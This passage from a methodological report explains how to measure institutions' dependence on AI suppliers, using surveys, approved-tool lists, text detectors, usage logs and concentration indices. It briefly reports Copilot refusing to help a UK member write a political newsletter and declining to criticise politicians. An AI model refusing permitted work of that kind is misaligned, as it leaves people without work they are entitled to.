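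Seventeen chambers or parliaments reported using external or commercially available tools, and 12 had developed at least one in-house. Finland's parliament and the European Parliament are in both groups, so 27 of the 36, or 75 percent, used some AI tool. Four others were considering using one, and five had no plans to.

Thirty respondents described the purpose of their AI tools, although only 27 had reported having any. The Czech Chamber of Deputies, for example, appears both among those still considering AI and among those using it to draft, summarise and research. It may have described planned uses.

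What respondents use AI for helps a monitor decide which replies belong in a register. Eighteen use it for drafting or summarising, 16 for research and 14 for translation. Five use it to analyse legislative proposals, which is the closest of these uses to a check on the government. Others use it to schedule meetings or detect unusual network traffic, uses that a register would list as supporting or leave out.

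The survey is much weaker on suppliers. COSAC (2026) published the replies in an annex, where the standard questions ask about purposes, risks, benefits and training, but not about the name of any product or company. Names appear only where an official volunteered them. The main report mentions three outside products:

- Denmark's parliament has made Microsoft Copilot available to its administrative staff.
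- Slovenia's National Assembly uses WithSecure Elements XDR, a security product.
- Spain's Senate may use NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, in future.

Microsoft therefore reaches at least 1 (3 percent) and at most 27 (75 percent) of the 36. The free-text replies in the annex could raise the lower limit, and one extra question in the next survey could resolve the remaining uncertainty.

A parliament's report that it developed its AI tools in-house is not evidence that it is independent of the big AI companies. COSAC places the French National Assembly only in its in-house group. *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026), from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments, describes a 2025 survey of the Assembly's administrative staff. It found that 41 percent used AI tools and that most of those users opened ChatGPT weekly. Both accounts can be true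 because COSAC asked what the institution had developed or adopted, while the Assembly asked its staff what they used.

The Assembly later adopted a charter under which staff may use cloud tools only with public information and must process internal or confidential material on the Assembly's own secure systems. The rule limits what staff can enter into ChatGPT, but much parliamentary research uses public documents, so a wrong summary of a published bill could still reach a committee.

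The worldwide figure is higher than the European one. According to the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), preliminary data for its next World e-Parliament Report show 88 percent of parliaments using AI. The 2024 edition put the figure at almost a third, according to *Use of artificial intelligence by parliaments* (2025), from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE).

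Such a large rise almost certainly reflects a real change, but 88 percent and COSAC's 75 percent are not directly comparable, since parliaments may count informal use in one survey and only official tools in another. The share of parliaments using AI is also of little further use for monitoring dependence, because a parliament that transcribes its debates with speech recognition counts the same as one that writes its questions to ministers with a chatbot. Once nearly every parliament uses AI, it is more useful to compare which suppliers they use and for which tasks.

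The IPU's account also suggests why official answers understate AI use. Participants from 23 parliaments at its May 2026 meeting said that AI use was often informal and undeclared. Some members buy their own tools, which leaves parliaments with procurement responsibilities they had not expected. A survey sent only to a parliament's IT department would miss many of these purchases.

### What an approved list proves

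Some legislatures decide centrally which AI products staff may use. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that the US Senate's administrative office has cleared the three chatbots for official data. Copilot is already part of the Senate's Microsoft software, and each employee can also have one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT.

These terms affect how many employees each supplier could reach. Microsoft could reach every employee, but Google and OpenAI must share the free licences, so if 70 percent of staff choose ChatGPT, Gemini can have at most 30 percent of the licences. Copilot has often used OpenAI's models, so a Senate with three approved products might still depend largely on one developer.

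The list is weaker evidence of actual use. It shows that a security office accepted a product for a certain kind of data, but not whether anybody used it, for which tasks, or what else staff were using. Permission and use can differ widely, as they do in the House of Representatives. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the House has cleared Claude as well as the Senate's three products. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and roughly half are in use. Counting every licence as a user would roughly double Microsoft's apparent reach through those licences.

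Staff also use tools that are not on the list. Representative Anna Paulina Luna told reporters that many staff use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, and that she prefers Grok, which neither chamber is known to have cleared. One aide exported years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account to keep track of dealings with reporters. A former senior Republican staffer described an office that subscribed to ChatGPT and Claude and let everyone use them as they liked. Most of the staff reporters interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of formal punishment for breaking them.

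Lists of approved products can also miss changes between years. In 2023 the Senate allowed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. The newer list has the same three companies, but staff can now use their products with official Senate data, so staff work can depend on these products far more. A monitor should record the permitted data and tasks beside each product name.

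Permission can also vary by task. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* describes a September 2024 House policy that requires staff to get a manager's approval before using AI to draft constituent letters or a member's talking points. Individual offices add their own restrictions. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may not use AI to generate final products such as speeches, and her office makes unannounced checks. The Senate's full policy is not public, and Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks AI in Congress, told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes its approved tools. The monitor often has to rely on leaked notices and interviews, which the register grades C.

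An approved product may also refuse some of the work. The House's Copilot declines requests to criticise parties, politicians or political groups. Britain's Parliament ran into a similar restriction with the same supplier. Davies (2026), in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, reports that Copilot blocked a member who was trying to write a newsletter, and that Parliament's digital staff were investigating with Microsoft. Such a filter is defensible in an office assistant, but criticising the government is part of a legislator's job. Staff who meet a refusal may also turn to a tool that isn't on the approved list, which would increase the use that the list doesn't record.

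Davies also shows why an entry should give the stage of adoption as well as the product name. As of April 2026 the British Parliament was still testing the full version of Copilot and had paused a wider rollout while staff checked whether it could bring up privileged documents through old sharing links. The target was 1,000 active users by April 2027. An entry that listed only "Microsoft Copilot" would make Parliament look as dependent as a legislature where half the staff use it every day.

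Dependence may be greatest in legislatures that have no list of approved AI tools. Many state legislatures have no rules on AI. South Dakota's state senators have no full-time staff, and one of them, Amber Hulse, told reporters that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. A survey that asked only whether each chamber uses AI would give the same result for the South Dakota Senate and the US House, even though a House member who lost access to a chatbot could give the work back to an aide.

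### Journalists and their employers

Surveys of journalists name specific AI products more often than surveys of parliaments do. Muck Rack, a company that sells software to public relations firms, asks journalists each year which AI tools they use. The Magazine Manager's *Tool Of The Trade* reports the main results for 2026.

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42% | 47% |
| Gemini | 13% | 22% |
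| Claude | 6% | 12% |
| None of the listed tools | 23% | 18% |

Therefore, 82 percent of journalists use at least one listed tool, and 57 percent of those users (47/82) use ChatGPT. About 35 percent of all journalists use AI but not ChatGPT, so an interruption to ChatGPT alone would leave their usual products running. These figures do not measure dependence on the underlying models, because a journalist who uses Copilot could still depend on OpenAI.

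Reported adoption can also rise because the survey's list of tools changed. If Muck Rack adds a popular tool to the choices, some people who would have ticked "none" are counted as users. Comparisons between years are safest for a product that was on both lists under the same name.

ChatGPT's gain of 5 points may not be real growth. With 1,000 independent replies in each year, a change of more than about 4.4 points would be hard to put down to chance. But journalists at the same company often use the same tools because one manager chose them. If each year's replies came from 100 newsrooms with ten journalists each, and answers within a newsroom had a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to only 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 270, independent replies. The threshold would then rise to about 8 points, which Gemini's gain of 9 points would just exceed and ChatGPT's would not.

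The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, surveyed about 1,000 British journalists in late 2024 and found that 56 percent used AI for work at least once a week. The difference between this figure and Muck Rack's 82 percent doesn't measure growth, because the Institute asked how often journalists used AI, while Muck Rack asked whether they used any of the tools it listed. The 56 percent also doesn't show which suppliers journalists relied on. It could serve as a baseline for a repeat survey of the same population, ideally one that also asks about named products.

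Surveys of individual journalists show the effects of a company-wide contract for an AI assistant but don't reveal the contract itself. Such a contract can change the tools of hundreds of journalists in a day, so a monitor should list these contracts separately. Most public information about them comes from announcements. The Financial Times, for example, bought access to ChatGPT for all its employees in 2024, the same year it licensed its journalism to OpenAI. The announcement confirms the vendor and the maximum number of users, but not how many reporters use the tool to examine documents or check facts.

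News companies can also depend on AI firms for licensing income. In 2023 the Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI and received access to the company's technology and expertise in return. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. The New York Times, which had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, licensed its work to Amazon in 2025 for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year.

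Depending on an AI company for licence payments differs from depending on its tools. An editor could replace a chatbot within a week and still be unable to replace the payments. A publisher might also hesitate to investigate a company whose licence is due for renewal, although a deal alone is not evidence that this has happened. Credits create both kinds of dependence, because a publisher can spend them only on the licensee's own products. They also obscure the publisher's use of those products, since its accounts may show income from OpenAI and little or no spending on OpenAI's products.

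The register needs a separate table for money, with the payer, the start and end dates, any payment in credits and the annual value as a percentage of the news organisation's revenue. Few publishers disclose the value of individual deals, so the last column will often hold a range or "unknown". These payments should not count towards task shares. A newspaper that earns a tenth of its revenue from Amazon and does all its document searches with Google depends on both companies, but for different things.

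### From ticked boxes to shares

Most surveys let people choose several tools, but a measure of concentration needs shares that add up to 100 percent. In a group of ten reporters, for example, four might use only ChatGPT, two ChatGPT and Gemini, one ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, one only Claude, and two no AI. There are three ways to report their answers.

| Supplier | Reach among all ten | Share of ticks | Share after an equal split |
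|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 70% | 58% | 67% |
| Google | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| Anthropic | 20% | 17% | 17% |

The reach figures add up to 120 percent, even though two reporters use no tools. Dividing each count by the 12 ticks gives shares that total 100 percent, but then a reporter with three tools counts three times as much as a reporter with one.

An equal split gives every user a weight of 1 and divides it among that person's tools. OpenAI receives 4 from the reporters who use only ChatGPT, a total of 1 from the two who use it with Gemini, and a third from the reporter with three tools, or 5.33 out of 8. Google and Anthropic score the same, although Google has more users, because nobody relies on Gemini alone. The equal split is usually closer to what a monitor wants to know.

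Equal splitting assumes that someone with two tools uses them equally, which will often be wrong. Where the survey asks about frequency, the monitor can instead divide each person's weight in proportion to days of use. A judge who uses Westlaw's AI daily and ChatGPT weekly then contributes 20/24, or 83 percent, to Thomson Reuters and 17 percent to OpenAI. The monitor should combine products with the same owner before splitting any weight. Under an equal split, someone who uses Westlaw's AI, CoCounsel and ChatGPT should then contribute half to Thomson Reuters and half to OpenAI, unless there is evidence that using two Thomson Reuters products means more use.

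Published totals alone don't allow either kind of splitting, because both depend on which tools each person ticked. For Muck Rack's 2026 figures, an equal split can give ChatGPT at most 57 percent of AI use, and only if none of its users had a second tool. The totals set no useful lower limit. Dividing ChatGPT's 47 percent by 81, the sum for the three named products, gives 58 percent, but that denominator leaves out every other tool on the list.

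A survey organisation can close this gap without releasing anyone's answers by publishing a table of how many people ticked each combination of tools, such as ChatGPT alone or both ChatGPT and Gemini, with the smallest groups merged to protect anonymity.

The shares in the table describe the eight reporters who use AI. To describe the whole newsroom, the monitor divides by ten instead of eight and adds the register's row for work without AI. OpenAI then has 53 percent, Google and Anthropic 13 percent each, and work without AI 20 percent.

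### Four questions every survey should ask

A survey for a dependence register can be short. The same questions suit a clerk, a committee researcher, an auditor or a reporter, provided the list of tasks matches the job.

1. "In the past four weeks, which AI tools did you use for each of these tasks? Include AI features inside other software, give the name shown on the screen, and mark whether the account was your employer's or your own."
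2. "Think of the last ten times you did each task. How many times did you use each tool, and how many times did you use no AI?"
3. "The last time you relied on an answer from the tool, did you open the original document before you used the answer?"
4. "If the tool stopped working tomorrow morning, what would you use instead, and how soon would the delay cause real harm?"

The account question in the first item separates approved from unapproved use. Neutral wording and a promise of anonymity help, because respondents who fear punishment will leave out the tools the monitor knows least about. The name shown on screen matters because "Copilot" or "Westlaw" can refer to several products. Few respondents could name the model correctly, so that question belongs with the institution's IT office or the vendor.

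Answers to the second question go directly into the register as shares of work. A researcher who used Westlaw's AI on four of the last ten occasions, ChatGPT on one and neither on the other five has shares of 0.4 for Westlaw, 0.1 for ChatGPT and 0.5 for neither. If someone used two tools on the same occasion, it should count as half an occasion for each. People remember ten recent occasions better than they estimate percentages, although those who do a task only twice a year will need a different scale.

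The third question, on how often staff check AI summaries against the original document, helps show how likely shared errors are to go uncaught. If two institutions use the same model for half their research, but staff at one open the original nine times in ten and staff at the other one time in ten, a false summary is far more likely to survive at the second. An inventory of AI use would show the two as identical. Respondents will probably overstate how often they check, so the reported rate is best read as an upper limit.

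Respondents answer the fourth question by naming the substitute they would use and the longest wait they could tolerate. The monitor still has to check each substitute layer by layer, since staff who would switch from ChatGPT to Copilot may find that both depend on OpenAI.

The number of replies a survey needs depends on the size of the institution. In an audit office of 300 people, 169 replies from a random sample would estimate a percentage near 50 to within 5 points. That is more than half the staff, so it makes sense to invite everyone and use the time saved on sampling to follow up with those who don't answer. In a court system with thousands of clerks, about 400 replies would give similar precision. Asking courts, legislatures and newsrooms the same questions in the same month would be more useful than enlarging any single survey, because their answers could be compared supplier by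 supplier.

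## Auditing what is really used

Surveys are weakest on the tools that an institution forbids. In 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, acknowledged that AI had helped to draft faulty orders. They said their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity, according to Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Neals blamed an intern whose law school prohibited using AI in the internship, and that he then banned AI in chambers. He gave this explanation in reply to a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. A search of the courts' contracts would probably have missed the intern's use of a chatbot.

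A judge's decision in Quebec cited cases that do not exist. Quebec's judges have no approved AI tool, so the judge must have used a commercial one (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). The fake citations exposed this use, but if the tool had given correct answers, the losing side would have had nothing to find. Scandals are therefore a poor guide to how common unapproved use is. In a poll at a webinar for parliaments, about a third of those who answered put their own parliament at a level where a few people use AI informally, without controls (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2026, *Transforming Parliaments webinar series*).

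A monitor can check self-reports in four ways, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Audit | Who has to cooperate | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling published text | Nobody | Share of the prose that AI wrote or rewrote | Research, summarising and choice of cases; usually the supplier |
| Network and licence logs | The institution | Which products staff open, and how many staff | Personal phones; models inside products |
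| Vendors' usage data | The vendor | Requests by feature, and the model behind each | Other vendors' products; personal accounts |
| Inspection on site | The institution and its staff | What a tool contributed to a particular decision | Work outside the sample |

### Estimating the AI-written share of a body of text

AI detectors work by comparing human and machine writing. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built one for British written statements and another for Swedish parliamentary motions, using the same steps:

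1. They took 1,400 texts from each country that predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when hardly any official prose could have come from a language model.
2. Google's Gemini summarised each text, and a model then wrote a full text from each summary. Gemini wrote all the Swedish texts and half the British ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the rest.
3. They counted each word and pair of words in both sets and gave it a starting weight of (a − h)/(a + h), where a is its count in the AI texts and h its count in the human ones. A phrase with 30 appearances in AI texts and 10 in human texts starts at +0.5.
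4. Software adjusted the weights repeatedly to reduce the number of wrong answers.
5. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights of its words and phrases, plus a constant. A total of zero or more means "AI".

The program correctly classified 95 percent of the single paragraphs it had not seen before in English and 97 percent in Swedish, but it wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the human-written paragraphs in English and 4.3 percent in Swedish. Whole documents are easier to classify because they contain more words. The program wrongly flagged one real document from Britain in 2021 and one from Sweden's 2021–22 session.

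A different method estimates the share for the whole collection without classifying any single document. Suppose a certain word appears in 2 percent of human sentences and 10 percent of AI sentences. If it appears in 3.2 percent of the sentences in a new batch, the AI share is (3.2 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 15 percent. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used many words at once. Their estimate is the share α that makes the observed sentences most probable, which means maximising

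Σ log[(1 − α)·H(x) + α·A(x)],

where H(x) and A(x) are the probabilities of sentence x under human and AI word frequencies. They fitted the human frequencies on texts from 2021, or 2019 for the United Nations, and then sampled up to 2,000 records a month for each kind of text, or a quarter for the UN, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Because this method accuses nobody in particular, it suits a monitor that publishes results about named institutions.

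Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with known shares of AI text. For UN press releases, the estimates were always 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points too high. The method estimated 13.1 percent for a mixture with 10 percent AI text and 15.6 percent for one with 12.5 percent. Their headline figure for late 2024, 13.7 percent, therefore corresponds to a true share of about 10.6 percent. Heavy human editing hides AI text and lowers the estimates, so Liang and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

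### Correcting for false positives

A detector that classifies whole documents needs a similar correction. Let p be the true share of AI documents, s the sensitivity (the proportion of AI documents that the detector catches) and q the false-positive rate (the proportion of human documents that it wrongly flags). The flagged share f is then sp + q(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (f − q)/(s − q).

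Suppose a detector with 90 percent sensitivity flags 9 percent of a newspaper's articles.

| False-positive rate | True share | Flagged articles that people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.089/0.899 = 9.9% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.08/0.89 = 9.0% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.04/0.85 = 4.7% | 53% |

At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the false positives and the missed articles happen to cancel out, so the flagged share matches the true share. At 5 percent, the true share is about half the flagged share, and most of the flagged articles are false positives. Low flagged shares are the most sensitive to this error. If the detector flags 1.7 percent of a newspaper's articles and the false-positive rate is 1 percent, the true share is only 0.8 percent.

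The safest way to measure q is to run the detector on the same institution's documents from before ChatGPT. Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a sample of the AI text that staff published. Paraphrasing can also sharply lower a detector's sensitivity. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which it cut a detector's accuracy on AI text from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. If 30 percent of a court's documents were AI-written and q were 1 percent, that detector would flag about 22 percent of them before paraphrasing and 2 percent after it. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that an institution isn't using AI, especially if staff have a reason to hide it.

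### Newspapers, press releases and official documents

The largest audit of newspapers, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers, published between June and September 2025, through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram classed 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as mixed, about 9.1 percent in all. Pangram staff co-wrote the study, but an independent evaluation also found a low false-positive rate, 0.08 percent. The detector flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces that three national papers published before December 2022. Correcting for false positives at these rates hardly changes the 9.1 percent, provided that the rate is as low for local news as for national opinion writing.

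A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98.4 percent of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and on 78.4 percent of 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. If the two agreed as often on mixed articles as on AI-generated ones, GPTZero would flag about 8.6 percent of the whole collection (0.784 × 9.1 + 0.016 × 90.9), close to Pangram's 9.1 percent. But they would still disagree on about one in five of the articles that Pangram flagged, which is a good reason to publish totals and not lists of articles.

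The differences between owners matter more to a dependence register than the total. Two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15 percent, while Hearst's was below 1 percent. Newspapers in a chain often share editors and software, so the chain is probably the right unit to ask about suppliers. Russell and colleagues also checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Only seven articles disclosed any AI use. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use and two prohibited it. Detection can't prove that anyone in those two newsrooms broke the rules, but an auditor can use it to decide where to ask.

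Flagged text may come from outside the institution. Russell and colleagues describe an article that a reporter apparently wrote without AI but that included an AI-generated quotation, probably from a source. Press releases can also bring AI text into newsrooms. Liang and colleagues analyzed 537,413 corporate press releases and estimated that the AI share on one distribution service, Newswire, was 23.8 percent in September 2024. They estimated a share of 17.7 percent in financial complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in August 2024, so a regulator can receive a good deal of AI text without using any AI.

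For parliaments, Suvanto and colleagues applied their program to 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions.

| Documents flagged | Britain, 2021 | Britain, to April 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a whole | 0.13% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| For at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

None of the documents disclosed any AI use. If 2.4 percent is the British false-positive rate and the program misses no AI text, the corrected figure for paragraphs in 2026 is (15.5 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or about 13 percent. It would be higher if the program misses some. The sharp British rise in whole documents is less certain, because about 260 statements are issued in four months at the usual pace, and 2.1 percent of those is five or six documents. Ministers issue the British statements, while members of parliament write the Swedish motions. The British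 result therefore belongs in the register under government departments, although the documents come from Parliament's website.

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) extended the method to 3,068 American and Chinese government documents from ten sources, again using Pangram, which helped fund the work. Almost no text was flagged in any of the sources in 2021, but four had statistically significant signs of AI writing by 2026. China's internet regulator had the highest average, with 13 percent of its text flagged, and *Military Review*, a US Army journal, averaged 10 percent. The *Military Review* result helps fill the gap the Defense Department leaves in the US inventory.

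Atkinson and O'Bryan found no signal in AI-related documents from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, or in news from the White House science office. None of the 86 Federal Register documents for 2026 were flagged, which is good evidence that the detectable share was below about 3.4 percent. But the science office had published only five documents, and finding none flagged among five is compatible with a share as high as 45 percent.

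The 2026 studies of American courts mostly measure what litigants file, not what judges write. The Decoder describes a test on 1,600 random federal complaints in which the detector Pangram flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* warns against trusting such figures too readily. One detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal prose is harder for detectors to classify because it has a narrow vocabulary and many stock passages.

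The Stanford researchers calibrated their detector on filings in which judges had already caught fictitious citations, so somebody had almost certainly used AI. They concluded that AI-assisted drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined in 2026. This calibration set is imperfect because careless filers may not write like careful ones, but using it is much better than relying on a detector's default settings.

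Applying these methods to judges' own opinions would be harder. In the survey of federal judges, only 1.8 percent reported using AI to draft documents for filing. Even if AI had written every opinion by those judges, a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag about 2.6 percent of all opinions, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in a sample of a few hundred.

A monitor that uses text detection should choose the documents, settings and baseline years before running the detector. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running it monthly on a fixed panel of sources and using changes in the results to decide where to look more closely.

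### Which developer's model wrote it

Pangram labels text as human, mixed or AI. Suvanto and colleagues trained their tool on text from two developers but merged it into one class. Neither tool identifies which supplier's model produced a text, and Atkinson and O'Bryan say the most important improvement still to make is identifying particular models reliably.

A monitor can try to identify which model wrote a document by having each candidate model write the same kinds of document and training a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier can only choose among the candidates, so it will misattribute text from any other model. A model that one company trained from another's base model may also resemble that base model, and human edits make the text harder to attribute.

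Even a fairly good classifier would distort a measure of concentration. Suppose there are five suppliers and the classifier is right 80 percent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other four. If the true shares are 60, 40, 0, 0 and 0 percent, the measured shares will be 50, 35, 5, 5 and 5. Such errors make a market look more diverse than it is. The false-positive formula corrects them here as well, since (0.50 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) is 0.60, but only if the monitor knows the error rates for that kind of document.

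Two other traces are more reliable when they exist. The first is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer can build into its model's output, but outsiders need the developer's help to detect it. The second is easier to check. ChatGPT has added a tag with its own name to the web addresses it supplies, so a footnote containing such a link is evidence that the researcher used ChatGPT, even if a person wrote every sentence.

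Apart from such accidents, the uses that matter most to accountability leave no trace in the finished text. A clerk can use one model to find precedents, an inspector can use another to pick fifty complaints, and a reporter can use a third to summarise a leaked archive. All three can then write in their own words. The Quebec courts' new guidelines add to the problem by letting judges use AI to rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence or decide the outcome. A detector may flag the permitted uses but cannot detect the forbidden ones.

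### Network and licence logs

The institution's records show some of this hidden use. The administrator's page for each approved product lists who has an account and when each person last used it. Sign-in records list the outside services that staff opened with their work login. Network logs list the sites that work devices contacted, including unapproved chatbots, and expense claims may include personal subscriptions.

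These records are most useful when combined. Suppose an audit office of 300 people has 100 licences for its approved assistant, and 60 people used it last month. Network logs show that 45 people visited other chatbots, 20 of whom also used the approved assistant. At least 85 people therefore used AI (60 + 45 − 20). A register based on licences would omit 25 of them, as well as the other chatbots visited by the 20 people who also used the approved assistant.

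Network logs don't show what task a tool was used for, and they can point to the wrong supplier. When a clerk uses CoCounsel, the court's network records a connection to Thomson Reuters. If Thomson Reuters then calls Anthropic's model from its own servers, the court's records won't show Anthropic. Copilot traffic may be hard to separate from other Microsoft traffic. The logs also miss personal phones on mobile networks, and a strict ban on AI tools may lead staff to use those phones instead.

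An institution that runs AI on its own machines can keep fuller records. The Spanish Senate, which chose to use its own hardware mainly for security, is building indicators of how its members and staff use AI and preparing an inventory for its transparency portal.

Outsiders can rarely audit actual use because, as Atkinson and O'Bryan observe, learning what usage logs contain often requires insider access or relying on the government's own account. There are also good reasons to keep raw logs from a monitor. A reporter's searches could identify a source, and an auditor's could alert a department to an unannounced inquiry. Lee describes judicial independence as deciding without influence from the executive, the legislature or the parties. If the Ministry of Justice agency that runs the courts in England and Wales collected judges' searches, the ministry, which is often a party to cases, could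 learn what a judge was considering.

Each institution can run the same query on its own logs and publish only totals by product and quarter. The query should collect no prompts, and the institution should delete the working file afterwards. An outside auditor can check the query and watch it run without seeing any names. Institutions need to merge groups of fewer than about ten people with others, because reporting that one judge in a court of three used Perplexity is close to an accusation. The judges' own governing body should control the process in courts, and newsrooms and legislators' offices will need the same control over theirs.

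### Usage data from vendors

Vendors can fill the biggest gap in the logs, because the company that runs a product knows which model answered each request. The model's developer usually knows less about the customer. Anthropic can count the requests that arrive from Thomson Reuters without knowing which came from courts, so the monitor should ask the product's vendor for:

- active users and requests each month, by institution and feature;
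- the percentage of each feature's requests that went to each developer's models;
- the cloud company that handled them;
- the dates on which the mix changed.

The second item would replace the 0-to-100 percent ranges that the register has to use for products with several models. No prompts or names are necessary.

These figures are still self-reported by a company with an interest in looking indispensable to customers and harmless to regulators. The institution can check the user totals against its sign-in records and the request totals against its bill. It should ask for the figures itself, ideally before it renews the contract. Chatbot companies could also count accounts that staff opened with an institution's email addresses, but not those the same people opened with private addresses.

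### Inspection on site

An audit office or inspectorate can visit, choose finished cases at random and work backwards from each decision. For each case, the inspector asks who found the relevant documents, opens the search or chat history if staff agree, and has someone repeat one step with the tool. This is the only one of the four audits that connects a supplier to a particular decision. It also checks whether staff opened the original documents.

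The time required limits the sample, since 60 cases at half a day each take 30 working days. If inspectors find no unapproved AI in any of them, the true rate is probably below 5 percent. If they find more, the result can correct quicker sources such as the register. Suppose the register's figure for staff use of AI is 20 percent of cases, and inspectors find it in 24 of the 60, or 40 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from 29 to 53 percent, so the register's figure is clearly too low, and the monitor should replace it with that range.

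Inspectors of a court should examine only the tools and how staff checked the results, not the merits of the judgment. A government auditor should not inspect a newspaper, which might instead appoint a retired editor to report only the totals. An audit office can't credibly inspect itself, but it could invite another country's audit office to do so.

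## Calculating concentration and overlap

Once audits have corrected the register, a monitor can turn it into a table of shares, with a row for each institution and a column for each supplier. Let s(i,v) be the share of institution i's AI-supported work that depends on supplier v, so that each row adds up to 1. The table can cover one task, such as legal research, or all of an institution's accountability tasks, weighted by importance. The same formulas apply whether the columns are products, model developers, cloud providers or countries.

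### Inside one institution

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of an institution is the sum of its squared shares:

H(i) = Σᵥ s(i,v)²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a market whose four firms hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent. The squares of these shares add up to 2,600, or 0.26 if the shares are written as fractions. Noguer i Alonso and Tasitsiomi (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Ownership Concentration, Overlap, and Dependence*, point out that such an index is also a probability. They write about investors and the stocks they own, but the same interpretation applies to institutions and their AI suppliers. If an inspector picks two pieces of an institution's AI-supported work at random, H(i) is the chance that both depend on the same supplier.

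The reciprocal, 1/H(i), is the effective number of suppliers. A newsroom that does two-thirds of its AI work with OpenAI and a sixth each with Google and Anthropic has an HHI of 0.5 and an effective number of 2, meaning its work is as concentrated as if it were split equally between two suppliers.

Supplier shares should be calculated only from work done with AI. Take a court that does 30 percent of its research in CoCounsel, 10 percent in Protégé and the rest by hand. The squares of 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 0.10, and the reciprocal gives an effective number of 10 suppliers, which makes no sense for a court with two. As shares of the AI-supported research, the figures are 75 and 25 percent, which give an HHI of 0.625 and an effective number of 1.6. The monitor should publish the effective number alongside the share of research done with AI, here 40 percent, so that light use doesn't look like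 heavy dependence.

### Between institutions

The overlap between institutions i and j is

O(i,j) = Σᵥ s(i,v) × s(j,v)

This is the chance that a random piece of work from one and a random piece from the other depend on the same supplier. An alternative is the common share, which adds up the smaller of the two shares for each supplier:

M(i,j) = Σᵥ min[s(i,v), s(j,v)]

Ecologists use the same sum to compare the species at two sites. The two measures can differ a great deal.

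| Court | Audit office | Overlap | Common share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with supplier A | A and four others, 20% each | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Five suppliers, 20% each | The same five, 20% each | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The common share is the total of the losses that would fall on both institutions if every supplier failed once, one after another. In the second row, every failure takes a fifth from each institution. In the first row, only A's failure affects both. The common share is therefore the better guide to outages. Overlap is better for errors, where the concern is whether two institutions examined the same case with the same tool.

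Overlap has to be calculated for each task before averaging. Suppose a court and a regulator both use supplier A for reading contracts and supplier B for reading emails, in equal amounts. Each supplier's overall share is 50% in both institutions, which gives an overlap of 0.5. But the court and the regulator use the same supplier for each task, so the overlap that matters is 1. If the regulator had assigned its suppliers the other way round, the overall figure would still be 0.5, but the overlap on each task would be 0.

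For a group of n institutions with equal weights, the pooled share of supplier v is P(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(i,v), and the pooled HHI is Σᵥ P(v)². Squaring P(v) multiplies each institution's share by its own and by everyone else's:

H(pool) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵥ s(i,v) × s(j,v)

This sum covers n² pairs. In n of them an institution is paired with itself, and the result is its own HHI. In the other n(n − 1) the two institutions are different, and the result is their overlap. Therefore

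H(pool) = (mean inside HHI)/n + ((n − 1)/n) × (mean overlap)

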